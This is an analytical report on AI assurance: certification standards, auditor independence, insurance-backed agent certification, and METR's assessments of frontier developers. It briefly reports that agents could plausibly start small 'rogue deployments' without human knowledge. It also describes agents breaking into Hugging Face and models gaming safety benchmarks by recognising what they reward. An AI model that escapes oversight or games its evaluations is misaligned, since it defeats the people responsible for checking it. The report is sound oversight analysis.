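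These audits will soon matter for the AI Act too. When a very large platform builds an AI system into its service, the European Union wants regulators to start with the risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. The first outside examination of a social network's new chatbot could therefore come months after launch, from a firm the network chose. The Commission's AI Office does not have to accept that firm's conclusions and can open its own investigation, demand access to the system and appoint independent auditors.

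## Certifying AI systems and accrediting the certifiers

European law lets most providers of high-risk AI assess their own systems, so a bank that wants outside evidence about a supplier may have to rely on a certificate the supplier obtained voluntarily. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI work.

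### Who checks the certifier

To get a certificate, the supplier of the loan model hires a certification body, whose auditors examine the supplier's policies and records and interview its staff. The bank can rarely judge for itself whether those auditors are any good, but it can check whether the certification body is accredited, meaning formally recognized as competent and impartial.

In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredits these certifiers using two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI (ISO, 2025).

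Accredited certification for AI is recent. UKAS started with a pilot group of seven certifiers and had 12 more in a second group. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to receive UKAS accreditation, in addition to its accreditation from the Dutch council. Firms without accreditation can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a bank should check who issued a certificate as well as which standard it names.

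National accreditation bodies are evaluated by teams from other countries, and those that pass recognise each other's decisions. There is no final authority above them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a similar arrangement among certifiers, who may not certify each other's certification work. National accreditors have less reason than certifiers to do each other favours, because they compete less for customers. But they may still compete for some, since a certifier can apply for accreditation in more than one country, as BSI's two accreditations show.

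A form used by NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, partly shows what an accreditor looks at. In the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the certifier lists which of its procedures meets each requirement, and the board's assessors mark "yes" or "no". A certifier with well-written procedures and lenient auditors could pass this part of the process. The certifier must also observe each of its auditors at work from time to time, but this check is not independent because the certifier does it itself.

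### What certifiers may not do

The NABCB form reproduces the international rules on impartiality, which are strictest about self-review. Neither a certifier nor a company it controls may sell advice on management systems to anyone. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars a certifier from advising its AI clients on information security, data protection or risk management.

An auditor may point out a weakness but may not recommend a specific solution. For example, the auditor could tell the loan-model supplier that nobody checks its training data for missing groups of borrowers, but could not draft a procedure for checking or suggest software to do it. The certifier may teach a public course that uses only generic information, but not a course for one client. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, and the rules specifically forbid avoiding this restriction by calling the work an "inspection"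 or "assessment".

Advice to a client from a company related to the certifier, such as another firm in the same group, counts as a significant threat to impartiality. The recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying the client. The same wait applies to individual auditors who have advised the client. The international rules are clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, which does not settle whether a notified body's sister company may sell advice. Certifiers also may not suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper if a client uses a particular consultancy.

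The rules do less to limit the influence of fees, and the supplier still chooses and pays its certifier. The certifier must evaluate its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but this requirement sets no limit on how much of that income may come from one client.

Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier what relevant information it will not share, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that information, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead. The rule is sensible, but a certifier that applies it strictly may lose the fee to one that does not.

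ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to have at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. An audit team leader must have taken part in at least three audits of AI management systems, but during a transition period of up to two years after 2025, three information-security audits are accepted instead. A team leader could therefore understand passwords and access controls well but know little about how an AI system, such as a credit model, fails.

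### A certified company with a bad model

Suppose a supplier's policy is to test every model on different groups of borrowers, record the results and have a senior manager decide whether to release it. The tests show that self-employed borrowers default at 15%, while the model predicts 5%. The manager writes that the error is acceptable because few of the supplier's customers lend to self-employed people, and signs the release.

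An auditor examining these records may find that the supplier followed its policy. A good auditor would ask how the manager assessed the risk and whether anyone warned the customers, and might report a failure on those points. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the model is accurate enough for a particular bank, so the supplier can deserve its certificate and still sell a model that would lose the bank money.

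The accreditor mainly examines how the certifier works, and the certifier examines how the supplier works. Only the supplier has to test the model. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality management system did not establish what was in PIP's breast implants.

To prevent misunderstanding, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The client may not put the certifier's mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one. If the client does, the certifier must act, for example by withdrawing the certificate. A hiring-software company therefore could not cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that its tests were fair.

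A bank can still use the certificate to check what was certified. The certificate must specify the activities and sites it covers and the version of the supplier's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier has chosen to apply. If the certificate covers only the supplier's chatbot team, it is irrelevant to the loan model.

### Britain's choice between people, processes and firms

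In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government had to decide which part of this system to develop first. An estimated 12,500 people worked in AI assurance in Britain, and the government thought the market could grow from about £1 billion to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to adopting AI.

Buyers, however, could not easily tell good assurers from bad ones. Technical standards were still developing, and existing certificates of competence were hard to judge. Assurers had trouble finding staff who understood machine learning, law and governance. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. That figure is only indirect evidence about assurers' work, because it describes tools they might use.

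The government compared three ways to improve quality, leaving aside the certification of AI products:

1. Certify or register people. An individual would show that they had the skills for the job, through training and examinations or through a review of their experience.

2. Certify processes. An assurer would get a quality mark for a particular method, such as its test for bias.

3. Accredit firms. UKAS would confirm that an assurer was competent, impartial and consistent.

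Certifying the processes assurers use could make their results easier to compare, but it can be slow and expensive. A 2021 survey about a computer security certification scheme found that approval took an average of six months to a year, and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. Assurers also combine methods differently for each client. The government feared that certifying a method too early would imply a consensus that did not exist and make the method harder to improve.

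Accreditation had the advantage of an established national body, but AI assurers offer such varied services that the government thought general requirements for them would be hard to write. There were also few standards to accredit them against.

The government chose to start with people because it thought a recognised profession would do the most in the near term for both quality and growth. Firms would be able to show that their staff were qualified, and newcomers would have a clearer route into the job. It suggested that certification might begin with AI auditing, a relatively mature specialism.

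This choice addresses the shortage of skills better than it addresses bias, because an expert auditor still works for a firm that wants the next contract. The Promontory staff who left the Dubai timelines out of a report on Standard Chartered understood the figures well enough to expect the bank to object. Of the three options, only accreditation directly examines whether a firm is impartial, but the government judged the market too immature to benefit fully from it.

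A profession can still help reduce bias if members who soften a report risk their careers. An employee could then cite the penalty when refusing a manager's request to do so. But the planned code of ethics is voluntary, so an assurer who breaks it could leave the scheme and keep working.

### Progress since the roadmap

In June 2026, the government launched the consortium that is to build the AI assurance profession. BCS, the computing institute that leads the consortium, lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the consortium's members. In its first year, the consortium is to produce a skills framework, a code of ethics that covers independence, a process for registering practitioners, and requirements for assurers' access to information. BSI sells AI certification, so it has a commercial interest in how the framework defines competence. The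 trade association techUK leads a separate industry advisory group, which includes companies that build and buy AI, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

The code and the skills framework were still in preparation in September 2026, according to techUK. The government had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but in its programme for a September conference, techUK still described the fund's priorities as something to settle as the fund opened. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop more reliable ways to compare AI systems.

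PECB (2026), which is outside the consortium, announced that on 18 August it had become the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems. This partly fills a gap the government found in 2025, but the certificates are tied to ISO/IEC 42001 and do not establish that the holder can test a model.

### Audits without an independent auditor

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and analysed 58 about system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with their surroundings. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role, and fewer than 5% (at most two) referred to an established standard or certification.

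Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal. Davis and colleagues suggest that access may be one reason, since a company's developers and managers already have the data and models that an outsider would have to request. They contrast this reliance on insiders with aviation, where outside auditors must complete specified training.

The review shows how loosely researchers use the word "audit", but not how many companies hire an independent auditor. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an auditing method instead of applying one, and the review excluded audits that looked only at a model. The researchers also searched databases in November 2024, before UKAS had accredited anyone for ISO/IEC 42001.

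### Two proposals for a profession

Practitioners disagree about which problems a profession of AI assurance would solve. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work on AI assurance, standards or training. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, produced the paper with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. The interviewees agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each an assurer needs and who should certify these skills.

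Some interviewees wanted standards to make assurance more consistent, while others complained that standards narrow the work in practice. Standards can do both, since a loan-model auditor with a checklist is less likely to forget an important test but also has an excuse to ignore a danger that is not on it.

Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying or accrediting assurers is "not a silver bullet". They recommend separate certification tracks, so that auditors of credit models and auditors of social media would share basic training and then specialise. They also want assurers to develop a strong ethical culture and, while regulation is weak, to explain how assurance helps clients' businesses. These last two aims can conflict, because an assurer that has sold a review as a way for the client to win customers will find it awkward to report findings that would drive customers away.

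Their definition of a third party is also stricter than ISO/IEC's because it requires the assurer to have no contract with the company it examines. By that definition, BSI is only a second party when it certifies a company that hired it, even if it carefully follows the rules on consultancy.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, puts more weight on professional discipline. Its March 2026 paper, *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, calls for professional bodies to keep public registers of their members, reassess members' competence, investigate complaints and publish the outcomes. It also calls for protected whistleblowing channels and funding for non-profit assurers. The paper is part of a series that Resaro's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* describes as a joint project between the Partnership and Resaro. Resaro is a company that tests AI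 systems and would benefit from greater demand for assurance.

The Partnership on AI suggests that members' agreements could let an overseeing body see information about their clients. This may be the most useful of these proposals and one of the least conspicuous. An investigator who receives a complaint about a loan-model review could then compare the published report with the test results and find any that the assurer left out. Otherwise, the investigator would have only the report. Comparing the two is closer to the re-checks in Gujarat than examining the assurer's qualifications is.

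The Partnership also wants assurers to carry professional indemnity insurance once it is widely available. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. Insurance helps a small assurer pay people it has harmed, but it can weaken the deterrent against dishonest reports. If an assurer owes £2 million for a dishonest report and its insurer pays £1.9 million, the assurer loses only £100,000, plus any increase in its premiums. Insurers often exclude deliberate dishonesty for this reason, but a claimant may find it hard to prove that a report was deliberately lenient.

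### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and the company with several roles

Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

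AIUC-1 addresses the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001 by covering a particular product. Its tests include attempts to make an agent leak data, give false answers or use tools it should not. Fieldguide (2026), a certified company that sells AI software to audit firms, describes thousands of hostile scenarios and new tests at least every quarter. Buyers therefore get repeated evidence of how the agent behaves.

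The drawback is that AIUC does several of the jobs that ISO/IEC's rules keep apart. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, and its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's controls, helps the client fix them and then tests the agent. An outside firm then carries out the certification audit.

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
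|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC | AIUC, with outside partners |
| Helps the client prepare | The client's staff or a consultant, but not the certifier | AIUC |
| Tests the product | Nobody, as part of certification | AIUC |
| Carries out the audit | A certification body | Schellman or another authorised firm |
| Provides insurance | Nobody, as part of certification | AIUC, with underwriters at Lloyd's |

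AIUC faces a self-review threat when it tests an agent it has helped to fix. A certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 could not advise a client on such fixes and then certify that client.

Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice, which removes one conflict from the final audit. However, the separation is incomplete if Schellman relies on AIUC's test results, because it would have to challenge the company behind the standard to report that the tests were too easy. An auditor could reduce this problem by repeating a random sample of the tests itself. Clients have some choice of auditor, as Sensiba names five firms besides itself, including BDO and Grant Thornton.

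In a Fieldguide press release, Schellman's chief executive also praised the company for undergoing "some of the most rigorous technical testing we've seen". A firm that audits against AIUC-1 looks less independent when it helps a certified company with its publicity, even if the praise is deserved.

AIUC also sells insurance, and describes its business as "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents" (quoted by Schellman). *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. This could make the tests stricter, because an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes a covered loss.

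The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. Suppose AIUC would earn $60,000 by passing a client's agent that has a serious flaw, and the flaw has a 5% chance of causing an insured loss of $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000. If AIUC had to pay all of it, it would do better to fail the agent. If it paid a tenth and the underwriters at Lloyd's paid the rest, its expected cost would be $10,000, so passing the agent would bring an expected gain of $50,000. The underwriters could respond by checking AIUC's tests or ending the arrangement, but they might need several years of claims to notice a problem. A buyer should therefore ask what share of a claim AIUC itself would pay.

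Insurance also does not cover some harms. In its paper on demand for assurance, the Partnership on AI warns that insurance will mainly cover legal liability and "is not a ready-made lever" for getting more companies to use assurers.

### Complaints about the SOC 2 market

The joint offering builds on a market whose quality is in dispute. In an August 2026 press release, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment*, the compliance firm RISCPoint accused the market of "repeating the mistakes that destroyed Arthur Andersen", the accounting firm that audited Enron while also selling it consulting. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in the subject, and its accusation carries less weight than a regulator's finding or a court judgment.

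The danger it describes is still plausible. Suppose a careful SOC 2 examination costs $40,000 and a superficial one $10,000. If customers check only that a supplier has a report, the supplier can save $30,000 by choosing the superficial one, and careful auditors lose business. Many factories in Gujarat behaved in much the same way. American accountants need a licence and AICPA members have a code of ethics, so a careless SOC 2 auditor risks professional discipline. But as in Gujarat, that threat has little effect unless someone examines the auditors' work.

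## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the evidence about their systems. A bank can test a supplier's loan model on old applications, but a frontier developer's customers cannot see how it trains its models, what its unreleased models can do, or how closely it monitors the AI agents its staff use. An outside assessor can usually learn these things only if the developer cooperates.

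### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the most detailed examples of such cooperation. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, new capabilities may arrive faster than the safeguards for them.

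METR had a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

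METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible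 for about 80% of the acceleration.

Access to unreleased models affected the result. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result exceeded these expectations, which is mild evidence of impartiality, since confirmation bias would have led the team towards a lower figure.

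### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviewed the part of the August 2026 report on automated research. METR had also read a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was a factor of just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two.

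METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator suggested a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it. Promontory defended its reports on Standard Chartered by saying that they contained no substantive errors, and the same could be said of Anthropic's sentence. A reader needs someone who has seen both versions to point out the omission.

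In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not establish that METR's review caused the change.

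METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

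METR got deeper access three months after that criticism, so Anthropic evidently did not punish METR for it. But one developer's behaviour over six months is weak evidence of how others would react, or of how Anthropic would react to a finding that it should not release a model.

### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

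Anthropic's reason is credible, because if rapid progress is dangerous, explaining how one company achieved it could increase the danger. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular deletion served.

The deletions especially affect METR's conclusion, reported by Mowshowitz, that it observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can examine the benchmark trend and decide whether 1.9 is a fair estimate, but they have to take METR's word that nothing is about to slow the trend, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

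METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before the assessment, set a higher standard. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on the hard scientific questions. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell how well it investigated, and a company can more easily hire a friendly evaluator.

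Cotra accepts that no investigation can be perfectly transparent. She cites METR's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code, yet she thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can. The November assessment does not give readers enough information to do this.

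When the evidence can't be published, a second evaluator could help by reading all of it under the same confidentiality terms and publishing only whether it reached the same conclusions. This would roughly match Gujarat's re-checks, although two evaluators with similar training and friends might make the same mistake. Mowshowitz supports the more forceful remedy of having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

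### What developers could change or stop

The terms of METR's assessments varied widely in 2026. In February and March it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light piece of work done under older terms. Misalignment means AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend.

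| Assessment | What METR saw | What a developer could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers | Their most capable internal models and other non-public information | Withdraw without explanation, or remove non-public information |
| October review of Anthropic's report | Only Anthropic's internal report | Veto the review, or remove any part of it |
| November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Remove non-public information, though METR could disclose this |

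Anthropic did not use its veto in October, and it removed nothing. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor edits and improved part of their method, but they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows the client can block publication may write more gently from the start. Outsiders also see only the reviews a company allowed, so they cannot count the ones it blocked.

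In its pilot, METR tested whether a developer's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

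METR is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal its departure, so readers can't tell whether more than four companies joined. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it was reluctant to contest them. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a customer choosing a supplier would want.

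In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Omitting such claims is good practice, but METR says that its need for strong working relationships with companies influenced these judgments. An assessor that wants to keep a company's goodwill may decide too readily that a claim is weak. As with Promontory's Dubai timelines, a log of the client's requests would not reveal these omissions, but METR, unlike Promontory, told its readers about them.

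### METR's money and its need for access

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

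Developers give METR a lot of free use of their models. METR used most of what Anthropic supplied for the November assessment to analyse data. Free use helps METR's research but has no cash value to its staff, so it probably matters less than a fee would. But if a developer withdrew this access, an evaluator that had planned its work around it would have to find money or cut its experiments.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained in a post that METR had not taken payment for evaluations because it puts independence and trustworthiness first. She added that METR has to compete with developers for staff, because it must understand the latest safety research well enough to question their arguments.

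Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and older industries. The researchers who audited pymetrics defended payment on similar grounds. Few evaluators could raise $71 million from donors, and a field that depends on philanthropy will stay small. But unless someone else assigns the work, as in Gujarat, a paid evaluator depends on the developer for its next contract.

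An evaluator that refuses payment from AI developers still depends on them for access. Donors may also fund METR partly because developers give it access, so losing that access could eventually reduce its income as well as its data.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

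Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Accountants call this a familiarity threat, and refusing money does not reduce it.

In its November reports, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a matter the company cared about, which answers part of this criticism. It does not answer the point about authority, because METR cannot order changes as a bank supervisor can. METR can only publish, and Anthropic can remove the evidence before publication.

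Working inside a company could also increase the threat that familiarity poses to evaluators' impartiality. By October, six METR employees had workspace and equipment at Anthropic and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who work alongside the engineers will understand the systems better but may find it harder to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Rotating the staff would reduce this threat, but new evaluators would spend their first weeks learning what their predecessors knew.

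### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, takes money from developers. Its *Funders* page lists work with OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch did two more FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. It also evaluated a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath that year.

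A company that pays for a benchmark has an interest in the scores, since people use them to compare its models with competitors' models. The largest danger is that the company sees the problems. Suppose a benchmark has 300 problems and a model can solve 60 of them (20%) without having trained on any. If the developer trains the model on 100 of the problems, and it then solves all of those and 20% of the rest, its score rises to 140 (47%). An evaluator such as Epoch could grade every answer accurately and still publish a misleading result.

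The usual protection is to withhold some of a benchmark's problems from its funder and report the score on those problems separately. Disclosing the funding also helps, but it must happen before people rely on the scores. Mathematicians who write the problems also have reason to want to know who is paying for the benchmark.

Epoch AI commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements. When it chooses partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it does not subsidise its partners.

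Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more capacity when its work matters most. The holding is still a financial interest in the industry Epoch measures. How much that matters depends on which shares Epoch owns and how large the holding is relative to its budget.

Most of Epoch's income comes from grants and donations. Of the roughly $50 million in donations for which the page gives an amount, about $48 million came from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. An evaluator that avoids depending on developers can therefore become dependent on a single donor.

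### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators negotiate their access one contract at a time, and the public rarely sees the terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these arrangements with audits at four levels of assurance, which indicate how much an auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

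To rule out a switch like PIP's, in which the developer shows the auditor one model and releases another, the auditor would have to keep checking which model was running on the developer's servers after the audit. Much of the technology for doing this without exposing the developer's secrets still has to be built.

One argument for giving auditors deep access is that some risks arise before a model is released. A developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public can, and someone could steal it during that time. Testing the released product would reveal neither problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of how the company makes safety decisions. They cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and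 social effects such as addiction to AI.

An auditor with deep access has secrets to protect. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

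Brundage and colleagues rely partly on financial disclosure to protect independence, and the AEF-1 standard already requires it of evaluators. But disclosure doesn't limit financial dependence, so an auditor that earned 80% of its revenue from one developer could comply by publishing the figure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is stricter in principle, since it says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic sets these criteria for its own evaluators and decides who meets them.

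Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the body's standards. The effect of the re-checks in Gujarat supports the idea of overseeing auditors.

Several contributors to the paper have an interest in its success because they work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo, or for AIUC, which combines certification with insurance. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, though people with experience of assessments are also the most likely to know where assessments fail.

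In her essay, Cotra raises the more basic objection that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for testing them. A model may do well on a safety benchmark because it learned in training to recognise what the benchmark rewards. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and thinks it is premature to talk of auditing.

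The two approaches suit different questions. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the security tests it promised, or whether a manager overruled the safety team. Nobody can yet audit the claim that a model will not try to escape human control, because there is no accepted measurement to repeat. If a developer buys an audit of its procedures and advertises it as evidence that its model will not try to escape, the public, like a job applicant who reads that a hiring tool "passed", will not know what was checked.

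### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

Companies publicly promised outside assessment in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, which signed it, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord does not specify who qualifies.

Because of the word "or", a developer could say it had kept its promise by hiring either an auditor or an evaluator. An auditor would check whether the company had kept its commitments, but an evaluator could simply measure how well a model performs on a set of tests, without checking whether the company had acted on the results.

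The accord also does not define "independent", so the term could cover evaluators with very different financial interests. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. METR refuses developers' money, whereas a consulting firm may hope to sell other services to the developer. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

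Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Starting in 2028, auditors will check whether each developer complies with its obligations, but developers will not need an auditor's approval for each release.

If a developer's models keep improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, an annual audit will have to cover about 23 months of progress at the old pace. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before deployment. Neither evaluation would have been much use if it had been left until an annual audit the following spring.

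A rule that required approval of each release would not cover models used only inside the company. In January 2025, METR published a note arguing that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate way to manage AI risks, because models can be dangerous before they are released to the public. A developer could pass every release test while its staff used a more powerful model with weak safeguards. An annual audit of the whole company could catch this if the auditor is allowed to examine internal use.

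### Private assessors and government testers

Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. Government testers have advantages that private auditors lack, and how the two compare depends on whether the criterion is independence, skill or access.

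A government tester does not need developers' fees or donors' grants, but it faces political pressure. A government that wants its AI industry to grow, or has just announced a partnership with a developer, may not welcome a report that the developer's best model is unsafe. The FCA selected projects for its trial partly for their contribution to growth. A private assessor can ignore the government's industrial policy unless the government is also its customer. METR is donor-funded but also takes money from public bodies in Britain and the EU, so it is not wholly separate from governments.

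Private organisations probably have more skilled staff than public bodies, because they can raise salaries faster. Barnes's account of competing with developers for staff applies at least as strongly to a public body with fixed pay scales. However, the people who best understand frontier models have often worked with those who build them, and they will keep those friendships if a government recruits them.

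The law can give a public body a right of access that no private assessor has. The EU's AI Office can demand access to systems it is investigating and appoint independent auditors. METR could see Anthropic's data only because Anthropic agreed, and developers that refuse such requests face little more than embarrassment. A developer can also turn away a government body that has no legal powers.

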